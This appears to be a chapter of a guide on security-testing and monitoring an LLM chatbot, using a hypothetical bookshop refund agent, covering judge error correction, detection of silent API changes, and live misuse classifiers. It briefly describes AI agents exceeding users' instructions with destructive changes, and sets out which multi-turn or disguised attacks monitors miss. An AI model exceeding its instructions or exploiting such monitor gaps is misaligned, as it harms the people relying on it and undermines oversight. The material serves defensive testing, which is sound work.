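If a test produces too many replies to read, the tester can estimate the judge's error rates on a sample and use them to correct its total count of successes. The correction uses the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of successful attacks that the judge flags. Specificity is the share of failed attacks that it does not flag.

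If the true success rate is *θ*, the judge will report

observed = sensitivity × *θ* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *θ*)

The first part is the real successes it catches and the second is its false alarms. Solving for *θ* gives

true rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This formula is a standard way to estimate how common something is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces it to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen.

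Suppose a judge flags 12% of the replies, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. The estimated true success rate is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.85, or about 8.2%. In a test of 1,000 replies, that means about 82 attacks succeeded. The 120 flagged replies would be 74 of those successes and 46 false alarms.

Gao suggests a simpler correction for judges that flag too many attacks as successful: multiply the reported rate by the judge's precision. This turns the HarmBench classifier's 53% into 44%, close to the annotators' 45%. It can't correct for a judge that misses most successes, such as Qwen2.5-7B, whose 8% would stay at about 8%.

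Precision also changes with how common real successes are, as AgentEval's many false reports illustrated. The judge in the worked example would have 94% precision on a set where 45% of attacks succeed, but 62% on a set where 8.2% do. A tester who measured precision on the first set and applied it to the second would report a success rate of 11% instead of 8.2%. Sensitivity and specificity don't depend directly on how common successes are, so they carry over better to new sets.

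*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, which means the judge is barely better than guessing. For Qwen2.5-3B, the weakest judge in Gao's study, the sum is about 1.05, so a change of one percentage point in its reported rate would move the corrected rate by about 19 points. If the sum is exactly 1, the formula divides by zero. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists better-than-random judgement among the method's assumptions.

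The formula can also produce impossible estimates. If the judge in the worked example flagged only 3% of replies, the estimated success rate would be −2.4%. Either chance probably affected the count, or the judge's specificity on these replies was probably higher than 0.95. A tester can report zero as the best estimate but should still give a margin of error.

Errors in the two inputs matter even with a good judge. Suppose the tester estimated the specificity of 0.95 from 100 harmless replies, five of which the judge wrongly flagged. With so few replies, the true specificity could easily be 0.89 or 0.98, which would make the corrected rate 1.3% or 11.4% instead of 8.2%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) therefore gives a confidence interval with the correction, and a way to divide human labelling between harmful and harmless replies that narrows the interval.

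The judge must also miss successes and raise false alarms at the same rates on the test as on the labelled sample. Chouldechova and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which attacks succeed half the time against each of two chatbots, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. But it tends to miss successes against the first and raise false alarms about the second, so it reports success rates of 46% and 60%. Correcting both figures with the same error rates would leave a false difference, so each chatbot needs its own labelled sample.

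If people can label a random sample of the test's own replies, the tester can use another method, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* calls PPI++. The simplest form takes the success rate that people found in the sample and adds the judge's rate on the whole test minus its rate on the sample. Suppose people find a 9% success rate in the sample, and the judge's rate is 13% on the same replies and 12% on the whole test. The estimate is 9 + (12 − 13), or 8%. The full method adjusts how much weight the difference gets. The sample has to include both replies that the judge passed and replies it flagged, because otherwise the tester can't find the successes the judge missed.

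### Margins of error

The six refunds in 40 tries are also subject to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate, calculated with the standard Wilson method, is about 7% to 29%. If a tester used this method on many tests, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. A thousand such emails might therefore produce 70 refunds or 290, instead of the 150 expected from the observed 15% rate. Halving the width of the interval would take roughly four times as many tries.

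A test with no successes needs an interval too. If an attack worked 1% of the time, the probability that 300 independent tries would all fail is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. The 95% upper bound after 300 failures is therefore about 1%. A quick approximation of this bound is 3 divided by the number of tries. At a rate of 1%, an attacker who sent 1,000 emails could expect ten refunds.

That bound applies only to the inputs tested, under the same conditions. If the tester sent one email 300 times and it always failed, the results are strong evidence about that email but almost none about a different one, because every failure may have had the same cause, such as a phrase that the filter recognises.

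To learn about new inputs, the tester has to count inputs instead of tries. The table shows what the tester can conclude from 300 failures if the inputs are a random sample of the ones the tester cares about.

| Test with no successes | 95% upper bound on the share of new inputs that would succeed, given the same number of tries each |
|---|---|
| 300 inputs, once each | 1% |
| 60 inputs, five times each | 4.9% |
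| 1 input, 300 times | 95% |

The bookshop's plan has 20 attack inputs for each combination of aim and route, and each input is tried five times. If no attack succeeds in a combination's 100 conversations, up to 14% of similar inputs could still work within five tries. Repeats help find attacks that work only occasionally, but after a few, the tester usually learns more about the overall risk by writing another input.

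If some attacks succeed, the tester can calculate an interval with a cluster bootstrap, which keeps related results together. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* used this technique because many of its 65,704 pairs came from the same scientific papers. The researchers drew papers at random, allowing repeats, and recalculated the corrected rate. They did this 10,000 times and took the range of the middle 95% of the results. They also varied the judge's sensitivity and specificity each time to account for uncertainty about the judge. The bookshop's tester would draw attack inputs at random and keep all five conversations for each one.

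Different inputs can also be related. For example, 300 emails may be rewordings of one trick. A tester's inputs also aren't a random sample of what attackers will send, so running them more times doesn't show how often new attacks would succeed. In CAISI's tests, the strongest existing attack on Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 11% of the time. Specialists then developed new attacks on one group of user tasks, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had set aside.

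## Noticing when the API changes and testing again

The sample report gives a refund rate of 15% for the afternoon of 3 December 2026. The true rate may change if the shop edits its system prompt that evening, or if the provider moves the model to different hardware a week later. Neither the shop nor the provider has to tell the tester. The web address stays the same and the replies look much the same. To know whether an old result still holds, the tester has to detect the change from the replies and then decide which tests to repeat.

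### Changes that nobody announced

Changes to its instructions made Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, behave oddly three times in 2025. In February it briefly stopped naming Elon Musk and Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, xAI blamed an employee and reversed the edit. In May Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that someone had bypassed the company's review process and edited the system prompt. xAI dated the edit to 14 May in a statement on 16 May, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

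In July 2025, Grok called itself "MechaHitler". NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) links this to a new line in its system prompt telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". xAI later said that an update to other code had brought back old instructions for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The company had promised in May to publish its system prompts, but a published prompt is a reliable guide to a model's instructions only if no other code adds to them.

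A service can also get worse when its instructions stay the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping faults in August and September 2025. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. This fault affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August, after a routine change in how the company distributed traffic. Another fault could put Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an English answer. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, and the first complaints were hard to distinguish from ordinary user feedback.

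The misrouting was "sticky", meaning that once a request reached the wrong server, its follow-ups probably would too. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted independently, a tester who sends 200 has an 80% chance of hitting at least one misrouted request. But if all 200 belong to one conversation, they may all reach the same server, and the chance could be close to 0.8%. The tester should therefore spread the requests over many new conversations.

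Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints in spring 2026 about Claude Code, its coding agent, to three changes in the deployer's layer that left the API untouched. One change added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of replies. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality, but a broader set of tests later found a 3% drop. Another change repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning, but only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour.

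A monitor on Anthropic's API would have missed all three changes. A monitor on Claude Code that opened a new session for every check would still have missed the deleted reasoning. The bookshop's tester therefore needs to monitor both the shop's own endpoint and the provider's, and to leave a few test conversations open overnight.

### Comparing replies from before and after

The same message can get different replies on the same day, so one changed reply doesn't show that the API has changed. The tester has to compare a collection of replies from before the suspected change with a collection from after it. These are samples from two distributions, *P* before and *Q* after. A two-sample test assumes that *P* = *Q* and measures how surprising the two collections would be if that were true.

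Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, applied this idea to language-model APIs. They asked a model to continue 25 short passages from Wikipedia, ten times each, for up to 50 tokens. Their measure of similarity, *k*, counts the positions at which two continuations of the same passage have the same token. The distance between the collections is

distance = average *k* within *P* + average *k* within *Q* − 2 × (average *k* between *P* and *Q*)

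Suppose two continuations from the same collection match at 20 positions on average, and two from different collections match at 17. The distance is 20 + 20 − 2 × 17 = 6. To find out whether 6 is large, the tester runs a permutation test, which shuffles the replies between the collections and recalculates the distance, perhaps 1,000 times. If only 12 shuffles give a distance of 6 or more, the *p*-value is 1.2%, which is fairly strong evidence of a change.

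Gao and colleagues tested for differences caused by watermarking the text or by quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save money. Their test had a median power, or share of real differences detected, of 77.4%. They then compared 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models with the weights Meta had published. In summer 2024, 11 of them differed, and each audit cost less than $1.

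They also trained a model briefly on programming examples, and the test could still detect the difference in its Wikipedia continuations. A monitor may therefore not need prompts about the subject of the new training.

### The probabilities behind one letter

Log probability tracking takes this to its limit, with a prompt consisting of the letter "x" and a reply of one token. Chauvin and colleagues record the log probabilities that the API returns for the likeliest first tokens. These values fluctuate, so the method averages each token's log probability over several requests. The test statistic is

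*S* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|

where *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the averages for token *i* before and after, and *n* is the number of different tokens. If a token is missing from one of the API's lists, it gets the lowest value on that list. A permutation test then shows whether *S* is unusually large.

The team tested log probability tracking on 290 altered versions of five small models. It had an area under the ROC curve of 0.915, compared with 0.670 for model equality testing. This measure is roughly the chance that a method ranks a changed model as more suspicious than an unchanged one, so guessing would score 0.5. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year with log probability tracking and $146 with model equality testing.

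For more than four months in 2025, the team checked 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour. They counted a suspected change only if *S* rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and exceeded 1, which corresponds to a typical token becoming about 2.7 times more or less likely. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or about one per endpoint every 14 months. The rate ranged from zero on OpenAI's 19 endpoints to more than two a year on Fireworks' endpoints.

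The team couldn't confirm the changes. Two providers didn't reply, and two refused to give details, although one, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected models with published weights, which users might expect to stay the same.

The method works only on the 23% of endpoints that return log probabilities. Providers can also make it more expensive by requiring longer outputs. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter.

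### Two words that nearly tie

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), a method that needs only the text of the reply. A border input is a prompt for which two or more possible first tokens have almost exactly the same score.

When a prompt leaves two tokens tied for most likely, a small change in the model can shift the output sharply at a very low temperature. At a temperature of 0.01, for example, each tied token appears half the time, but if an update raises one token's score by 0.05, its probability rises to 99.3%. At a temperature of 1, the same update would raise it only to about 51%. If one token is already well ahead, a small update makes no visible difference at low temperature.

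Exact ties between the most likely first tokens should be rare, but rounding and batching make near-ties behave like real ones. To find prompts with such ties, called border inputs, B3IT sends random short prompts three times each at the lowest available temperature and keeps any that produce different first tokens. Finding a border input took fewer than 1,500 requests on most of the commercial APIs. B3IT then collects 50 replies to each chosen prompt as a reference.

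For later checks, the team chose five prompts with three replies each. A single prompt would be unreliable because, with two equally likely tokens, all three replies would give the same token 25% of the time (2 × (½)³), and the other would seem to be missing even if the API hadn't changed. The chance of this happening on all five prompts at once is about 0.1% (0.25⁵).

B3IT measures the difference on each prompt as half the sum of the absolute changes in each token's share, then averages the results over the prompts. If a prompt's replies were originally split evenly between two tokens, three new replies score 0.5 when they are identical and about 0.17 when they split two to one. An unchanged endpoint therefore averages about 0.25, and one where every tie has broken averages 0.5. B3IT worked better with ten replies to each of five prompts than with 50 replies to one.

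B3IT scored 0.9 on altered versions of nine models, with hourly checks costing $2.2 a year. The next-best text-only method, a temperature-0 version of model equality testing, scored 0.61, and reaching 0.88 with it cost $67 a year.

The team also watched 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes. The company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model on 29 January 2026.

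An outsider testing the bookshop's chatbot probably can't use B3IT, because the chat window doesn't let them set the temperature. B3IT also fails if the model reasons before answering and the API hides the reasoning, since the tester then can't see the first token. The shop can run B3IT on the provider's API if that API lets it set a low temperature and see the first token.

### Checking often without constant false alarms

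A monitor that runs every hour performs 8,760 tests a year. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the tester can expect 438 false alarms a year. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) avoid this by adding up evidence over time.

The technique, called e-values, works like betting from an account that starts with one unit. Each bet is that the endpoint has changed, at odds that are fair if it hasn't. If nothing has changed, the balance has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20 units, however long the monitor runs. If the endpoint has changed, the bets tend to win and the balance grows.

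The Stability Monitor sends 800 short requests at a time, typically every few hours, and compares the meanings of the replies with a baseline. After an alarm, the latest replies become the new baseline. The monitor keeps using the same prompts after a change, whereas B3IT may have to search for new ties. In controlled trials, the monitor detected a change of model, quantization or serving software at the next check. It took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

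In November 2025, almost every check of DeepInfra's live endpoint for the model Kimi K2 raised an alarm. The endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, raised none. When an endpoint triggers alarms as often as DeepInfra's did, the monitor is of little use as an alarm, but it does show that a security result may not hold the next day.

### When the provider may be hiding the change

Providers have a financial reason to serve a cheaper model than the one they charge for, so the tester has to allow for deliberate concealment. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that a dishonest provider could recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model, or use the cheaper model for only a small share of requests.

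Asking the model what it is doesn't help much. Cai and colleagues found that models usually gave only a family name, and that a system prompt could make them give the wrong one. Classifiers trained to recognise a model's writing did no better than guessing when the substitute was a quantized version of the same model. Cai and colleagues suggest secure hardware that can prove which model it runs, but that requires the provider's cooperation.

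Ordinary-looking questions make an audit harder to recognise. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends each of 100 such questions to the API once and runs the genuine model locally 100 times per question. It then ranks the API's reply to each question among the genuine model's replies by how predictable the words are. If the models are the same, the API's reply is equally likely to land at any rank. The test reliably detected hidden system prompts designed to remove safety rules, so it is useful for security as well as billing. It rarely detected mild quantization in two of three models, and it works only for models whose weights are public.

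Honest providers also choose their own temperatures, penalties for repeated words and default system prompts. *CertClaim* (2026) criticises earlier tests for comparing a service with a single reference configuration, because an honest change of settings then looks like a model substitution. *API-TAIL* (2026) deals with this by adjusting for settings that shift all the replies together, then counting the replies that the claimed model would still be very unlikely to produce.

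With 200 requests, *API-TAIL* wrongly flagged any of 26 honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. When a different model answered 10% of requests, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Two older tests, adjusted to tolerate the same range of honest settings, detected no substitutions in the paper's comparisons. But *API-TAIL* missed every substitution in one setting, where the substitute was an older release from the same developer.

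For chatbots that use tools, *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares which tools a model chooses instead of what it writes. The test caught every substitution among 630 pairs of models and had a 7% false-alarm rate when the provider had added its own system prompt. The bookshop could use this method because, unlike its customers, it can see the tool calls.

A provider or reseller can also serve the right model but reduce how much it reasons. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?*, tested for this by sending the same problem twice, once at the reasoning level the customer had paid for and once at a lower level. If the reseller secretly uses the lower level for both, either answer is equally likely to be better, so the paid level would win seven times in a row only 0.8% of the time. Six of seven commercial resellers failed on at least one model.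 A failure doesn't prove cheating, because the method couldn't certify seven of the 27 models in the main evaluation, but it is a good reason to investigate further. If the bookshop's model reasons less than it did during the security test, the old results may not apply, even though an identity test would still confirm that it's the right model.

### What an alarm leaves open

An alarm means that the replies have changed, perhaps because the provider patched a jailbreak, weakened a safeguard or replaced a broken machine. In December 2025, an alarm from Stability Monitor led the provider Parasail to confirm that it had switched hardware after a failure. The alarm did not indicate whether the model had become easier to attack.

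A shop that monitors both the provider's API and its own chatbot can narrow down the cause of an alarm. An alarm on both suggests that the provider changed something, while an alarm on the chatbot alone suggests a change in the shop's prompt, filters or data. An outsider can also try to identify the model to find out whether it is different. In *AdaptPrint*, Li, Zhang and Meng (2026) picked the right model from 27 candidates 80.6% of the time by asking questions suited to the service and comparing the replies. The method can't identify a model that isn't among the candidates.

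It is even harder to interpret a monitor that detects no change. The reply to "x" stays exactly the same if the shop removes a filter that only blocks attacks, or if someone deletes the ownership check from the refund tool. A provider could also recognise an identical request that arrives every hour and keep its answer constant, although Chauvin and colleagues think the harm to its reputation if this were discovered would outweigh the benefit. The tester can vary the schedule and add ordinary customer questions, but monitoring harmless replies can't replace repeated security tests.

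### What to rerun, and when

Regression testing means rerunning old tests after a change to see whether anything broke. The bookshop's fixed set takes 2,400 conversations, which is too many to repeat after every alarm. The attacks on the refund tool and their controls take 600 conversations, which finish in 40 minutes at four messages each and one request per second. The shop could use a schedule like this one.

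| Event | Rerun first | Then |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor raises an alarm | The monitor's own check, then the refund attacks and their controls | The whole fixed set, if the refund results have moved |
| The provider announces a new model | The whole fixed set, on the old and new models side by side | New adaptive attacks, a new map of the chatbot's steps and a new labelled sample for the judge |
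| The shop edits its prompt or filters | The whole fixed set | The saved workflow tests |
| The shop fixes a flaw | The original attack and new ones with the same aim | Everything that passed before the fix |
| Three months pass without an alarm | The whole fixed set | New adaptive attacks |

Without the controls, a new model that refuses more customers would look like a security improvement. When a provider announces a replacement, the shop should also run the comparison while the old model is still available, because afterwards it will have only the saved traces to compare against.

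Anthropic adopted a similar policy after its troubles with Claude Code. It now runs a broad set of tests for each model whenever someone edits the system prompt. If a change might make the model less intelligent, Anthropic also adds a waiting period and releases the change gradually. The bookshop could send 5% of its customers to a new version first, but it would still need the test copy to see how that version handles attacks, since few of those customers would attempt one.

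Small differences between runs are often due to chance. Suppose two attacks in 100 succeeded before an update and six in 100 succeeded after it. If the tester repeatedly shuffles the eight successes at random among the 200 conversations, at least six land in the post-update group about 14% of the time. The tester should run more conversations before attributing the increase to the update.

### Telling a repaired flaw from a blocked phrase

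Suppose the shop says it has fixed the flaw in the sample report. The tester sends the original email five more times and gets no refund. This is weak evidence of a fix, because an attack that works 15% of the time fails five times in a row 44% of the time. It takes 19 failures in a row to bring that chance below 5%, and more if the original rate was lower than 15%.

Even 19 failures show only that this particular email has stopped working. The shop may have added a check to the refund tool, or it may have set a filter to reject a phrase in the email. Three more tests can distinguish between these fixes.

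| Test | If the shop repaired the tool | If the shop blocked a phrase |
|---|---|---|
| New emails with the same aim, by someone who hasn't seen the fix | No refunds | Some refunds |
| A harmless email containing the old phrase | A normal reply | A refusal or no reply |
| A request for the wrong account's refund, sent straight to the tool | The tool rejects it | The tool pays |

Only the shop can run the last test, which gives the clearest answer, so an outsider has to rely on the first two. If the new emails all fail, the outsider can report that the fix worked against that many emails, but not that the tool now checks who placed the order.

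Blocking a phrase can be a sensible stopgap while the shop repairs the tool. But the block can also hide the flaw, which may then reappear if someone removes the block. Something similar happened at Anthropic. In December 2024, its engineers found that their software sometimes dropped the most likely token, and they added a workaround. In August 2025, they rewrote the code and removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed a deeper fault that sometimes gave completely wrong results.

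The bookshop should therefore keep the stranger's email in its fixed set of tests after closing the report, along with the new emails and the direct test of the tool. Anyone who wants to remove an old filter rule can then run those tests on the copy of the payment system first.

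## Monitoring live requests for malicious input

A tester wrote or chose all 240 attack inputs in the bookshop's fixed test set. The live chatbot gets messages from thousands of strangers, some of whom will try attacks the tester never thought of. To catch these attacks, the shop can monitor live traffic by recording messages, replies and tool calls and checking them for signs of an attack. The tester can then add any new attacks to the fixed set.

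Testers know which messages are attacks because they sent them, but nobody has a list of the attacks in live traffic. If an attack raises no alert, a shop using the chatbot may learn about it only from a customer's complaint or a discrepancy in its accounts, or may never learn about it.

### What the provider and the shop can each see

If someone tries the same injection on fifty shops that use the same model, each shop sees only one odd email, while the provider sees all fifty. The provider can also read the model's reasoning and its activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. But only the shop has the order records needed to judge a refund request.

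Both views matter when an API key is stolen. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes criminals who stole keys from a company they had broken into and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. To the provider, those requests came from a legitimate customer's account. If someone stole the bookshop's key, the shop could notice charges for requests missing from its own log.

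Some malicious operations are spread across too many services for any one company to see in full. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), attackers rarely use only one platform, and some use different models for different parts of the work.

The bookshop can help the provider by labelling each request with the user who sent it. OpenAI lets API customers do this with a safety identifier. If someone attacks the shop's chatbot, OpenAI can then act against that user instead of the shop's whole account.

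### Designing the log

A useful log entry for the bookshop contains the time, the account, a conversation identifier, the customer's message, and any email or document the model read. It also contains each tool call with its result, the reply, every filter's score, and the versions of the model, system prompt and filters. The log should show where each piece of text came from, so that staff can tell whether a malicious instruction was typed by the customer or arrived in a stranger's email. The version numbers help staff connect a jump in alerts to a change in the service.

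The conversation identifier is easy to overlook. OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra for agents that exceed their users' instructions, for example by making destructive changes nobody requested. Some API requests have no lasting identifier. The monitor still checks them, but it can't join them into one conversation or pause it automatically. The bookshop would have a similar problem if its log treated six emails from one stranger as six unrelated conversations.

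Logging doesn't detect malicious input by itself, but the other checks can use only what is logged. If the log leaves out tool results, for example, staff can't see that a tool changed the amount of a refund. Storage is usually cheap, but keeping customers' conversations is a privacy risk.

### Rules for known patterns

The simplest check compares new material with a list of known bad material. OpenAI (2025) includes blocklists and hash-matching among its guardrails. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, so a service can recognise a known file without a person looking at it.

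Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* gives an idea of how much hash lists can catch. In the first half of 2026, the company sent 15,079 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual abuse material. Hash-matching accounted for 12,614 of them, or 84%, and a classifier that looks for material not yet on any list accounted for another 2,018.

Pattern rules take almost no compute to run, and staff can see why one raised an alert. They work less well on text because attackers can easily reword it. The bookshop's best rule would check replies instead of messages and raise an alert if a planted marker appears outside an authorised test.

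### Classifiers that read each message

A classifier can flag a message that nobody has seen before. One kind is a separate language model that reads the text, which is flexible but takes a lot of compute. Another is a probe, a small program that reads the activations of the model it protects.

Probes need little computation because they reuse activations the model has already computed. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, calculate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Even a small separate language model, with 4 billion parameters, needs about 8 billion. But the bookshop can't use a probe on a rented model because it can't read the activations.

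Providers often combine the two kinds in a cascade, using a cheap check to select which requests go to an expensive one. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade that detects requests for help with cyberattacks. The system allows requests with very low probe scores, flags those with very high scores, and uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model to classify the rest. The cascade made slightly fewer errors than running Flash on every request, though the margins of error overlapped, and it cost about a fiftieth as much.

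OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra with a cascade in which a fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a reasoning model decides whether to block the reply. In higher-risk uses, a probe can interrupt a reply, which triggers a second check. If that check finds nothing harmful, the reply continues, and a customer might notice only a short delay.

### Published accuracy and cost

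Developers have published results for several of these systems, but they measured different things.

| System | Attacks detected | Harmless traffic affected | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first version, 2025 | Reported separately, on test attacks | Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points | 23.7% more computing |
| Anthropic's later version, 2026 | One serious weakness found in about 198,000 attempts | At most 0.05% of queries refused | 3.5% of the previous version's cost |
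| Google DeepMind's probe, 2026 | 91% of short attacks | 0.7% of ordinary coding requests flagged | Less than a ten-thousandth of a language-model classifier's cost |
| Reflection AI's probe, 2026 | 93.1% of harmful passages | Threshold set to flag at most 5% of difficult harmless sessions | 0.6% lower output speed, plus an extra graphics processor |

The first row comes from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which measured refusals on 5,000 real conversations. An increase of 0.38 percentage points is only 19 conversations, so the true figure could easily be 0.24 or 0.59.

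Cunningham and colleagues had much more data for the second row. They ran the new system on live traffic for a month without letting it block anything, a method called shadow deployment. The probe sent 5.5% of the traffic to the second classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05% of queries. Some of those queries were presumably real attacks, so the false-alarm rate is at most about 0.05%.

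The team counted a weakness as serious if one technique got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the previous version and one in 198,000 attempts on the newer version. At the earlier rate, they would have found three or four in 198,000 attempts, so the result is encouraging but could be luck.

The results in the last row come from *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026). A language model reading the same passages caught 72.7%. The 5% limit applied to harmless sessions chosen to be difficult, so ordinary traffic should cause fewer false alarms. However, another language model labelled the passages and left out any it couldn't classify consistently, so the 93.1% excludes the most ambiguous cases.

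A single average can also hide large differences between kinds of traffic. Kramár and colleagues report separate error rates for each kind.

| Traffic | Error | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests | False alarm | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Harmless questions about security | False alarm | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| Harmless conversations about security | False alarm | 19.7% | 11.5% |
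| Short attacks | Miss | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks that build up over a conversation | Miss | 13.5% | 26.3% |
| Attacks that another model had disguised | Miss | 20.7% | 42.5% |

A security company that used either classifier would get far more false alarms than the bookshop. Both classifiers also missed more of the attacks that develop over several messages, which is a reason to monitor whole conversations and accounts.

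### Signals from a session or an account

One blocked message is weak evidence that a customer is malicious, since filters also block harmless messages. If the shop raises an alert only after three blocked messages, the earlier filter that wrongly blocks 4% of harmless messages at random would trigger an alert in about 0.1% of harmless six-message conversations. An attacker who sends six messages, each with a 50% chance of being blocked, would trigger one about 66% of the time. But wrongful blocks may not be random, since a customer asking about programming manuals might trip the filter repeatedly.

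Bursts of near-identical requests are another useful signal. An attack that works 15% of the time usually needs several tries, and forty similar requests stand out even if each looks harmless. But a class of students with the same assignment can produce a similar burst, and so can a customer repeating a question the chatbot doesn't understand.

Providers can also look for links between accounts. Anthropic checks account metadata for networks that resell access to its models. It accuses Alibaba of secretly collecting Claude's answers to train Alibaba's own models, in a campaign that peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is fewer than 900 per account, which a busy business might send legitimately, so the campaign's scale is clear only when the accounts are viewed together. Evidence can also come from outside the service. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025)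 mentions an account registered with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages.

Checks on accounts need longer records than checks on messages, and they can implicate innocent people who share an office network. They also miss misuse that consists of ordinary-looking tasks. In one of Anthropic's cases, a buyer supplying Russian government and defence customers used Claude for price requests, tender documents and supplier searches that seemed "individually mundane".

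### Checks on what the tools do

The refund tool's records are the shop's best evidence. The tool should already reject a refund to the wrong account. A monitor can flag refunds that are allowed individually but suspicious together, such as forty in one night to accounts opened that week. The wording of the attacker's messages doesn't matter, because the monitor checks only where the money went.

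Someone who knows the business needs to interpret the results of these checks, because forty refunds in a night might follow a theft of login details or a publisher's recall of a misprinted book. The checks also miss harm that doesn't involve a tool, such as a reply that reveals an address.

Timing matters more for actions than for text, because a service can hold back a suspicious reply but may not be able to recover money it has paid out. OpenAI's monitor for GPT-6 Astra runs alongside the agent, and the company acknowledges that a harmful action can happen before the monitor intervenes. The bookshop should therefore check large refunds before the tool pays them, and can review small ones afterwards.

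### How providers discovered misuse

Anthropic gets its leads from detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. Its published cases show how one lead can expose a much larger operation.

In May 2026, a classifier correctly blocked requests for help with a grant application. A military institute was to carry out the proposed research, which could have made a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous. The military connection led Anthropic to investigate further, and it found a platform that gave dozens of researchers access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it. Anthropic would have missed the platform if it had looked only at the blocked requests.

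In another case, a company ran dating apps on which more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people over two weeks, while advertising the service as fully human. No single exchange revealed the deception, and the instructions to the model looked like those of an ordinary role-play app.

Some operators expose themselves by using a chatbot for office work. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* describes how accounts in an influence operation asked ChatGPT to edit internal work reports that discussed the group's security precautions.

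These reports can't show what share of misuse the companies catch, because they include only cases that someone found. Anthropic also chose its most notable cases, not typical ones. When it searched 30 days of activity linked to the institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, and 1,000 of them (0.1%) are malicious. A classifier that catches 95% of the malicious requests raises 950 correct alerts. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless requests, it raises 9,990 false alerts. Only 950 of the 10,940 alerts, or 8.7%, are correct.

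In general, if a share *π* of requests are malicious, the classifier catches a share *r* of those, and it has a false-alarm rate *f*, then

share of alerts that are real = *rπ* / (*rπ* + *f*(1 − *π*))

When attacks are rare, *f* has far more effect than *r*. The table shows what happens if the service improves one part of the system at a time.

| System | Alerts | Real attacks flagged | Share of alerts that are real | Attacks missed |
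|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 10,940 | 950 | 8.7% | 50 |
| Classifier that catches every attack | 10,990 | 1,000 | 9.1% | 0 |
| False-alarm rate cut to 0.1% | 1,949 | 950 | 48.7% | 50 |
| Second check that keeps 90% of real alerts and 10% of false ones | 1,854 | 855 | 46.1% | 145 |

If each alert takes two minutes to read, the original classifier's alerts take 365 hours to review. Adding a second check reduces this to 62 hours, but the system then misses 95 more attacks.

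The second check must also make different mistakes from the first. If it passed on half of the first check's false alarms instead of a tenth, staff would still have 5,850 alerts to read. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate language model agreed less about test attacks than two language models did. Pairing the probe with a language model also stopped more attacks than pairing the two language models.

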